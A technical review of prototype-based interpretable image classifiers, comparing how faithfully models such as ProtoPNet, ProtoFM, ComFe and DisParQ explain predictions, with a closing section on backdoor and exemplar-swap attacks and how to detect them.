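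ProtoPNet's activation fell by 23.7% on average with a ResNet-34 backbone, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. TesNet's activation fell by only 3.4%. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without its special losses and found it just as robust, so they suspect that its similarity function makes it robust.

The percentage drop in similarity depends on the similarity function, which matters for any comparison between models. Suppose altering the background raises the squared distance between a patch and a prototype from 0.01 to 0.1, with both vectors scaled to length one. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls from 4.6 to 2.4, a drop of 48%, while cosine similarity falls from 0.995 to 0.95, a drop of less than 5%. The same movement of the embedding therefore produces a percentage drop about ten times larger in ProtoPNet than in a model that uses cosine similarity.

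### ProtoQuant's results

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) applied the benchmark to a head on frozen backbones. After learning its codebook, the head computes a softmax over each patch's cosines to all prototypes, keeps each prototype's highest value in the image, and sums these values using non-negative class weights.

The first four rows below are results from Sacha and colleagues, and the others come from Janusz and colleagues. (For ProtoTree, the table in *ProtoQuant* mostly repeats ProtoPNet's figures, so the row here uses the original ones.)

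| Model | Backbone | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 8.2 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-34 | 6.5 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 12.1 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 4.8 |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 5.8 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-tiny | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.92 | 1.73 |
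| ProtoQuant | DeiT-S | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 85.21 | 0.35 |
| ProtoViT | vision transformer | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 85.40 | 2.60 |
| InfoDisent | vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 83.66 | 16.45 |

With DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, ProtoQuant's activation and accuracy barely change, but its box moves by 20.3%. Janusz and colleagues attribute the movement to inaccurate methods of visualising activations.

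This is plausible because of how the benchmark draws its box. DeiT-S divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, so the top 10% is about 20 patches. If a prototype clearly matches only three, the other 17 are just the highest-scoring of the patches that don't clearly match, and small changes can reorder them. A single stray patch at the edge can then stretch the box across the image while the best match stays where it was. Tracking only the best patch would show whether this happened. The cause makes little difference to users, because the explanation shows them the box.

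InfoDisent, another head for frozen backbones, has the opposite pattern, with a location change of only 0.37 but a loss of 16.45 points of accuracy. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the explanation marks the same region before and after the change while the prediction often becomes wrong, so a steady box would not show that the evidence lies inside it.

However, almost 14 prototypes from other classes overtook InfoDisent's top prototype on average, which is hard to reconcile with an activation drop of 0.11%. If 0.11 and 0.37 are fractions rather than percentages, the activation fell by 11% and the box moved by 37%, more than for any other model in the table.

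It is also unclear whether ProtoQuant's 0.07 is a fraction or a percentage. As a fraction, it would be 7%, very close to the convolutional version's 6.80%. Janusz and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two versions to the stability of the transformer's global attention. But global attention also lets pixels outside the box affect the patches inside it, so one might have expected the transformer to do worse. The rank and accuracy results don't depend on which reading is right, and ProtoQuant does better than every other model in the table on both.

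ProtoQuant's softmax may hide some leakage as well, because it does not change when all of a patch's cosines fall by the same amount.

None of these tests used DINOv2. Janusz and colleagues used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, so their results don't measure how much the regions marked by ComFe or ProtoFM depend on pixels outside them. DINOv2's patch-level objective trains the network to predict hidden patches from their surroundings, which might make its embeddings depend more on context. In the test by Aniraj and colleagues, however, DINOv2 was only slightly less part-specific than the original DINO, which lacks that objective.

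Running the benchmark on DINOv2 would still give only a lower bound on misalignment. Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest change that any alteration outside the marked region can cause, and a 40-step attack may not find that alteration. Replacing the bird's head with another species' head, for example, might change the wing's embedding far more than noise does.

### Training for alignment and narrower receptive fields

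Sacha and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce misalignment during training. One passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's marked region blacked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The other, masking augmentation, covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise.

Masking augmentation alone reduced ProtoPNet's activation change on CUB from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the second pass at its highest weight lowered activation change to 1.7% and reduced location change from 24.0% to 8.5%, with accuracy at 76.5%.

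The benefit depends on the model and the data. On Stanford Cars, masking augmentation alone left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28%, while the second pass alone, at its highest weight, reduced it to 1.7%. But the altered images still lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 points with either method alone, compared with 1.4 points with both. Training ProtoPool with both methods barely reduced how far its box moved. The augmentation adds almost nothing to training time, while the second pass adds about 40%.

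Both methods work by changing the backbone, which a head on a frozen transformer cannot do. A head with a trained projector, such as ProtoFM, might learn to ignore directions in the embedding that carry context. ComFe has no trained projector and compares patches in the original embedding space.

Another option is to use a network with a smaller receptive field, which is the area of the image that each output depends on. Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG16, an older convolutional network with a smaller receptive field. ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%. TesNet lost 2.3 points of accuracy. ResNet-34 and VGG16 also differ in other ways, so the receptive field may not explain all of the change in activation or accuracy.

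Aniraj and colleagues tested several vision transformers trained to keep information local. One of these, SelfPatch, had a part specificity of 4.7 points on birds and 5.6 on faces with normal attention, compared with 3.2 and 1.8 for DINOv2. Its score on faces is still far below the 26 points that isolation achieves.

### A second pass on the selected parts

One can also restrict a transformer's receptive field directly, by blocking attention. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classifier, iFAM, that does this. Its first stage uses the whole image to select the relevant patches, and its second stage classifies the image from those patches alone.

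The first stage is *PDiscoFormer* (2024), an earlier model by the same group. It compares each patch embedding with a learned prototype for every part and one for the background, and turns the distances into weights that are close to 0 or 1. iFAM rounds these to exactly 0 or 1 and merges the parts into a single mask. Every attention layer of the second stage then computes

softmax( QKᵀ/√D + M ) V

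Here the scores in QKᵀ/√D determine how much information each patch receives from every other patch, and V holds that information. M_ij is 0 if the mask includes both patches i and j, and −∞ otherwise.

Suppose a head patch has scores of 2 for itself, 1 for a second head patch and 1 for a patch of water. Without the mask, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so about a fifth of the mixture comes from the water. If the mask excludes the water, its score becomes −∞, its weight becomes 0, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

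Masking only the final embeddings can still let the background influence the prediction, even when the mask is correct. Aniraj and colleagues compared this with masking from the start on Waterbirds, a dataset that places CUB's birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. With correct outlines of the birds as masks, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 97.2% when the mask was applied from the start and 84.0% when it was applied only to the final embeddings.

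iFAM has to find its own masks, and it does so at little cost in accuracy. On a test that swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 93.1% with a background from the same class to 87.1% with a random one. iFAM's fell from 93.5% to 91.1%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, iFAM reached 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for DINOv2.

Because iFAM merges all the parts into one mask, information can still pass from a bird's head to its wing. The 2026 model by Aniraj and colleagues closes this route by giving each part its own copy of the class token and allowing attention only within the part. This is about 2.1 times slower than a single pass, at 143 images per second instead of 310. It can also reduce accuracy considerably:

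| Model | Birds, attributes | Faces, attributes | Chest X-rays, findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Second pass with isolated parts | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Both passes added together | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

The first two columns are mean average precision and the last is AUROC. The score for birds barely drops, which again suggests that each part of a bird carries much of the information by itself. The larger drops for faces and X-rays show how much the single pass gained from other parts of the image.

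Aniraj and colleagues argue that adding the two passes avoids a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the first pass has access to the whole image, so the combined prediction is no longer guaranteed to use evidence only from the marked part.

The masks have to be strict. On X-rays, the part that best predicted a finding touched the radiologists' region 58% of the time with a single pass, 28% with soft masks (values between 0 and 1) throughout, and 76% with strict masks for the output and soft masks only for the training updates. Strict masks also change what the first stage learns to mark, because the marked region has to include everything the model uses. Without them, the first stage can mark a small patch while the model gets the rest of its information through attention.

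Even with strict masking, information from outside the marked region can affect the prediction, because the first stage processes the whole image before choosing the mask. Earlier work cited in the iFAM paper found that a selector trained only to improve classification can encode the class in the pattern of patches it selects. PDiscoFormer's additional losses, which favour smooth and coherent parts, are meant to make this harder, but they do not rule it out.

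The 2026 model also finetunes its second backbone, so it loses some of the efficiency that makes frozen heads attractive. Blocking attention in a frozen backbone could still be used to check an existing head. If ComFe marks a wing, a developer could run DINOv2 again with attention confined to the wing's patches and compare the new embeddings with the old ones. Similar embeddings and an unchanged class would suggest that the evidence is in the wing. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because either the missing context or the unusual input could have caused it.

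## Whether the listed parts account for the prediction

Even if a prototype marks the same part in every photograph, and its score comes from the pixels it marks, the explanation can still misstate why the model chose a class. Three questions remain:

- Does removing a listed part change the output, and by about as much as the explanation indicates?
- Do the listed parts add up to the score, or are they a small selection from hundreds of contributions?
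- Do the listed parts include what distinguishes the chosen class from its closest rivals?

The listed parts can account for most of a class's score without explaining why that class scored higher than another. Suppose a woodpecker's score sheet lists its beak, wings and tail. Removing any of them may lower the score, and together they may make up most of it. But if a rival species has the same beak, wings and tail, the sheet doesn't explain why the woodpecker scored higher.

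### Deleting parts of synthetic birds

Hesse and colleagues published FunnyBirds in 2023 to test explanations by changing the picture. Each class of bird is a fixed combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and a renderer can redraw any bird without one of its parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a tail this way avoids the problem of covering it with a grey rectangle in a photograph, which would produce a picture unlike the training images.

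The tests need an importance value for each part, but a prototype model produces one for each prototype. Turbé and colleagues therefore divide each prototype's contribution among the patches, in proportion to its assignment weights. For patch i and class d, the importance is

I_id = Σ_n W_dn h_n · A_in / Σ_j A_jn

Suppose a beak prototype contributes 4.0 to the score, and its assignment weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three patches and zero elsewhere. Splitting the 4.0 in proportion to these weights gives the patches 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0. If the first two patches are on the beak and the third is on the eye, the beak's importance is 3.0 and the eye's is 1.0.

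These values add up to the class score, but ProtoFM computes that score differently. It averages only the k best patches to get the presence h_n, while the formula assigns credit to every patch with a nonzero assignment weight. FunnyBirds therefore tests a reasonable way of converting the model's arithmetic into part contributions, and some errors may come from the conversion.

The main tests are these:

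- **Single deletion** removes one part at a time and checks whether the parts with the highest importance cause the largest drops in the score.
- **Preservation** keeps only the parts that the explanation treats as important. The predicted class should stay the same.
- **Deletion** removes those parts and keeps the rest. The predicted class should change.
- **Distractibility** finds the parts whose removal barely affects the output, and checks that the explanation gives them little importance.
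- **Target sensitivity** compares explanations for two other classes. If the bird shares its beak and wings with class X, and its feet and tail with class Y, the explanation of the score for X should favour the beak and wings, and the explanation for Y should favour the feet and tail.

Single deletion removes one part at a time and computes the rank correlation between the importance the explanation gives each part and the drop in score when that part is removed. Suppose the explanation ranks the parts as beak, wing, tail, foot and eye, but removing the tail lowers the score more than removing the wing does. If the other three are in the right order, the correlation is 0.9. Doubling all the importance values would not change it, so the test checks the order of the parts but not whether a part credited with a third of the score contributes a third.

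Turbé and colleagues ran the tests on four models. Higher is better in every column:

| Model | Single deletion | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Target sensitivity | Mean explainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
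| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

ProtoFM's mean of 0.92 is also higher than the means of all 24 combinations of models and explanation methods that Hesse and colleagues had tested. But two of the five values in the mean, classification accuracy and independence from the background, inflate it, because all four models score at least 0.94 on both. Without those two, the mean falls to 0.88 for ProtoFM, 0.78 for ProtoViT, 0.62 for ST-ProtoPNet and 0.40 for PIP-Net, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

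ProtoFM's weakest result is on single deletion, where ProtoViT does slightly better. The preservation and deletion tests show that ProtoFM's explanations usually identify a set of parts that decides the class, but they are less reliable about which part in the set matters most.

PIP-Net scored zero on target sensitivity, even though its prototypes were perfectly consistent and it classified 99% of the birds correctly. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features the model used to tell classes apart, a problem that a person looking only at the prototypes would have missed.

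PIP-Net's short explanations may account for part of the zero. A prediction uses two prototypes on average. If neither has any weight for class X, the explanation of the score for X gives every part zero importance, so it can't favour the beak and wings. That would be a milder fault than crediting the wrong parts, but it wouldn't explain the preservation score of 0.22, which concerns the class the model did predict.

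The mean explainability score also barely depends on part consistency. Removing ProtoFM's alignment or assignment loss greatly reduced consistency but lowered the mean score only from 0.92 to 0.90. A prototype can mark the beak of one bird and the foot of another and still be given the right amount of credit for the prediction in both images.

FunnyBirds has only five parts, and its classes differ only in those parts. Real bird species can also differ in plumage, proportions or colour gradients that extend over several parts, and these cannot be deleted the way a single part can. A high score on FunnyBirds is therefore good evidence about a head's arithmetic, but weaker evidence about its explanations for CUB.

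### How much of the score a sheet displays

ProtoFM's score is a plain sum of contributions, so the full list of them always accounts for it. But most score sheets show only three or four prototypes. Turbé and colleagues note that these often contribute less than half of the final score, and that the sheets don't indicate this.

ProtoViT is an extreme case, with an average of 504 prototypes of non-zero importance per prediction on FunnyBirds. If all the contributions are positive and the four largest are each 20 times the average, those four still make up only 16% of the score. A sheet showing only those four would look the same as one from a model that used only four prototypes.

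Turbé and colleagues propose printing the missing figure on every sheet. Their measure, Score Explained by Composition (SEC), is the sum of the displayed contributions divided by the total score. In this invented sheet for a woodpecker, the model used six prototypes and the sheet displays the top four:

| Prototype | Displayed | Contribution to red-bellied woodpecker | Contribution to the runner-up | Difference |
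| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crown | yes | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Barred back | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Beak | yes | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Tail | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wing edge | no | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Foot | no | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total | | 10.0 | 9.4 | +0.6 |

The four displayed prototypes contribute 8.5 of the predicted class's score of 10.0, so SEC is 85%. But they contribute 8.7 to the runner-up's score, so on their own they would slightly favour the runner-up. The wing edge, which the sheet omits, decided the prediction.

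Coverage is therefore a poor measure of contrast. Sorting the sheet's prototypes by the last column would show why the model predicted one species rather than another. This would need no new computation, because a linear head already has both sets of contributions. DINO-QPM uses five features per class, so they all fit on one sheet.

SEC is also harder to interpret in heads with negative weights, such as ProtoPNet, because it can exceed 100%. If the displayed prototypes contribute 6.0 and the hidden ones −2.0, the score is 4.0 and SEC is 150%. ProtoFM avoids this because its weights can't be negative.

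ComFe has no such sum. In the earlier two-prototype example, one image prototype supplied almost all of the wing patch's probability for species A, so showing that prototype alone would account for nearly the whole score. But that probability depends on the rival class prototypes, so an explanation can include every contribution to the score and still omit the comparison with those rivals that produced it.

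### Removal tests for ComFe and DisParQ

Mannix and colleagues tested whether ComFe's explanations are faithful by editing photographs from Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. When they removed regions that ComFe had not marked as informative, including some that one might expect to matter, its output stayed similar. When they removed the regions it had marked, ComFe gave every breed a low probability and classified the picture as background.

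This is the result expected from a faithful explanation, but the evidence is illustrated examples, with no success rate reported. Examples chosen for a figure can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Even if five randomly chosen photographs all behaved as expected, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. ComFe's explanations also change with the random seed, so the result for one trained head may not hold for another.

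The edits have no comparison either. Removing a large part of a cat would probably lower any classifier's confidence, whatever its explanation had marked. A more informative test would compare the drop in confidence from removing the region ComFe marked in each test photograph with the drop from removing an equally large unmarked region of the animal. The edited images would still be unnatural, and context leakage would complicate the test because deleting one region also changes the embeddings of the remaining patches.

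Pardyl and colleagues avoid editing pixels by removing parts from the model's description of the image. DisParQ describes an image by at most 16 prototypes, their locations, and a code for how each part looks. A small transformer, the decoder, turns this description into a single vector that imitates DINOv2's class token, and a linear layer classifies the vector. To test a part, they delete its prototype from the description, run the decoder again, and record how much the logit of the predicted class falls. (A logit is a class score before the softmax.)

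The four largest drops made up 56% to 100% of the total positive drop. Suppose that deleting a picture's prototypes one at a time lowers the logit by 3.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, while deleting an eighth raises it by 0.6. The positive drops add up to 6.7 and the four largest to 5.8, so their share is 87%. If 16 prototypes mattered equally, the share would be 25%. DisParQ's predictions are clearly more concentrated than that, though at the lower end of the range a list of four parts omits 44% of the total positive drop.

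The percentage leaves out prototypes that counted against the predicted class, such as the eighth one in the example. It is also a share of the total of the drops, not of the logit. The two would be the same in ProtoFM, because deleting a term from a sum lowers the sum by exactly that term. DisParQ's decoder lets the prototypes affect one another, so the drops don't have to add up to the logit.

Suppose a bird's head and its wing each suffice to identify the species. Deleting either one might lower the logit by only 0.1, because the decoder can rely on the other, while deleting both lowers it by 4.0. Deleting parts one at a time would then rank both near the bottom. Conversely, if two parts are informative only in combination, deleting either one removes their joint effect, so that effect is counted twice. Deleting pairs of prototypes would reveal both kinds of cases, and 16 prototypes form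 only 120 pairs.

Deleting a prototype may also give the decoder a kind of input that was rare or absent in training. Some of the drop could then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. The same objection applies to blanking out pixels.

A list of parts omits some of the information DisParQ uses. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the appearance codes and kept the prototypes and their locations, linear-probe accuracy fell by 12.2 points. A list such as "head, wing, tail" doesn't include what kind of head it is, which may decide the prediction for closely related species. Pardyl and colleagues also caution that their prototypes alone don't show that predictions are causally grounded.

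### Replacing prototypes with random ones

Removal tests check whether a trained model depends on a particular part. Another approach is to train the same head with meaningless prototypes, to test whether the content of the prototypes matters at all. If this head does equally well, the original head's accuracy is not evidence that its prototypes contribute what their labels suggest.

Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, ran this control on a system that recognises physical objects from the class token of a frozen DINOv2. Each object has one prototype, a list of 45 numbers that is derived from a scan and describes the object's three-dimensional shape. A small trained network converts the image features into 45 numbers, and the class score is proportional to the cosine similarity between these numbers and the object's prototype. The full system combines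 this score with the cosine similarity between the image features and the average features of the object's training images.

A good result would seem to show that the system recognises objects by shape. Tao and colleagues compared the real prototypes with two kinds of replacement, and trained the small network again each time:

- Random prototypes describe the shapes of randomly generated blobs.
- Permuted prototypes are the real ones assigned to the wrong objects, so that a screw might have the shape of a gear.

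The wrong assignment might do no harm. For example, if the screw's prototype is (1, 0) and the gear's is (0, 1), the network learns to turn pictures of screws into (1, 0). With the prototypes swapped, it learns to turn those pictures into (0, 1) instead. In both cases, all the information comes from the class labels, and the prototypes are only arbitrary targets.

The datasets were T-LESS, with 28 industrial parts that have little surface texture; HOPE, with 28 household objects; and FGIP, with 18 gears, nuts and screws that Tao and colleagues photographed themselves. The table gives the percentage of test images that the system classified correctly:

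| Dataset | Output | Real prototypes | Random | Permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-LESS | trained head alone | 56.6 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| T-LESS | full system | 59.1 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| HOPE | trained head alone | 45.9 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| HOPE | full system | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.3 |
| FGIP | trained head alone | 90.4 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| FGIP | full system | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

In the full system, the real prototypes are never more than half a point better than either replacement, and on FGIP they are worse. Their only clear advantage is on HOPE, where the head alone does 2.8 points better with the real prototypes than with permuted ones (95% interval 0.8 to 4.7), but this advantage disappears in the full system. With a different frozen backbone, MetaCLIP-H, the head alone does about 2 points worse on HOPE with the real prototypes than with the replacements.

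An ordinary logistic regression on the same features and labels, with no prototypes, reached 58.6% on T-LESS, 43.3% on HOPE and 91.6% on FGIP. It came within half a point of the full system on T-LESS and beat it on the other two datasets.

The result of this control experiment doesn't show that the content of the prototypes in ComFe and ProtoFM is irrelevant. The experiment's prototypes stand for whole objects, come from scans, and stay fixed while the network learns to match them, whereas those in ComFe and ProtoFM stand for parts or classes in images, and training adjusts them.

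The content of the prototypes can become irrelevant when a trained network sits between them and the frozen features. ProtoFM has such a network in its projector, and ComFe has one in its decoder. Unlike the system of Tao and colleagues, both also have losses that tie the outcome to the original patch embeddings, so arbitrary prototypes would probably hurt their performance more.

In heads that compare prototypes directly with frozen embeddings, no trained network can adapt to a permutation. Tao and colleagues also tested this case by permuting the average image features, and accuracy fell from 56.0% to 1.3% on T-LESS, from 39.9% to 2.1% on HOPE and from 80.3% to 1.0% on FGIP. Permuting the gazelle model's part-set prototypes without retraining should also sharply reduce accuracy.

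The assignment can matter even when the network is trained. Tao and colleagues ran the permutation on Hyperspherical Prototype Networks, an earlier model whose fixed prototypes place classes with related meanings close together. They trained the whole network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 57.1% with the original assignment and 50.0% with permuted ones, and the original was more accurate in all 25 paired comparisons. The two systems differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference explains the contrast.

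The same control would take little compute to run on ComFe. A developer could give each species the class prototypes of another, hold them fixed, and train a new decoder. If accuracy recovered almost completely, the decoder would not need the content of the class prototypes to classify birds, and a high similarity to an exemplar would be weak evidence that the two birds look alike.

### Activations that guarantee the class

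SEC measures how much of the score a sheet displays, but the woodpecker example shows that 85% may not be enough to determine the class. An abductive latent explanation instead lists prototype activations whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the values of the unlisted activations. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from models that use Euclidean distance, such as ProtoPNet, to others, including those that use cosine similarity.

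The simplest version lists the most active prototypes in order. Every unlisted prototype then has an activation no higher than the smallest one listed, and no lower than the minimum that the model allows. Suppose classes A and B have three prototypes each, all with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the other. The minimum activation is 0. In one image, A's prototypes have activations of 5, 4 and 3, and B's have 2, 1 and 1. The method adds one activation at a time:

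| Listed activations | Lowest possible score for A | Highest possible score for B | Class guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | no |
| 5, 4 | 9 | 12 | no |
| 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 9 | yes |

A sheet limited to two entries would have shown the right class and the strongest evidence for it, but another image with the same two activations could belong to class B. The number of entries needed for a guarantee varies from image to image and isn't known in advance.

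The lists can grow quickly with the number of prototypes. If B had ten prototypes instead of three, its score could be as high as 30 with the same three listed activations. Ten prototypes at 1.2 would equal A's 12, so the list would have to continue at least until its smallest activation fell below 1.2, and include every prototype above that value, from any class. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes on CUB, and many bird heads look alike, so a guarantee could take far more entries than the few a person would read.

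The positions of the prototypes can shorten the list. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it can't also be close to a prototype far away from the first. For vectors of length one, Soria and colleagues use this bound, where a is the patch's cosine similarity to a listed prototype and b is the similarity between the listed prototype and an unlisted one:

ab − √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) ≤ cosine to the unlisted prototype ≤ ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)

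If a patch has a cosine of 0.9 to a crown prototype, and the crown and wing prototypes have a cosine of 0.2 to each other, the patch's cosine to the wing prototype must be between −0.25 and 0.61, rather than anywhere from −1 to 1. A second listed similarity narrows this range further, because the patch must lie in the overlap of two regions on the sphere. Soria and colleagues enclose this overlap in a single circular region, which makes the new bounds quick to compute.

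These bounds apply to one patch at a time, but a prototype's activation is usually the maximum over all patches. Showing that the wing prototype has a low activation therefore requires ruling out a close match at every patch in the image, so an explanation made of patch-prototype pairs can have many entries even when it involves few prototypes.

Soria and colleagues compute subset-minimal sets, meaning that no entry can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A smaller set with different entries may exist. The guarantee also covers every combination of activations that the bounds permit, including some that no real photograph would produce, so the sets may be larger than a user needs in practice.

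A guarantee of this kind establishes both coverage and contrast, because it holds against every rival class. However, it starts from the activations and does not explain why the backbone gave a patch its embedding. The guarantee would still be valid if a prototype illustrated with a woodpecker's crown were responding to the bark behind it.

### Deliberate manipulation

The explanations discussed so far were incomplete or inaccurate by accident, but people can also deliberately attack models that are interpretable by design. *Birds Look Like Cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes two kinds of attack on prototype networks. One manipulates the prototypes so that the model explains its predictions with misleading examples. The other plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the image. Baniecki and Biecek argue that plausible pictures give users a false sense of security,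 because people tend to see the resemblance that the explanation suggests.

In these attacks, the attacker controls the model or its training, as the supplier of a finished classifier would. Hoffmann and colleagues instead altered the photograph and left the model unchanged.

A frozen backbone makes some of this harder, because anyone can compare its weights with the published ones and detect a change to even one of them. The head has no public original to compare with, so an attacker could still hide a backdoor there. In heads that keep their prototypes as trained, the exemplars are only pictures stored beside the model, so an attacker could also replace the picture of a woodpecker's crown with one of a car's bumper, or of a more convincing crown, without changing any prediction.

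A user who has the training images can detect such a swap by searching again for each prototype's nearest region and checking that the result is the same picture. This confirms that the picture belongs to the prototype, but it wouldn't expose a head that an attacker had trained to reach its decisions in some other way. The removal and permutation tests would be more likely to expose such a head.
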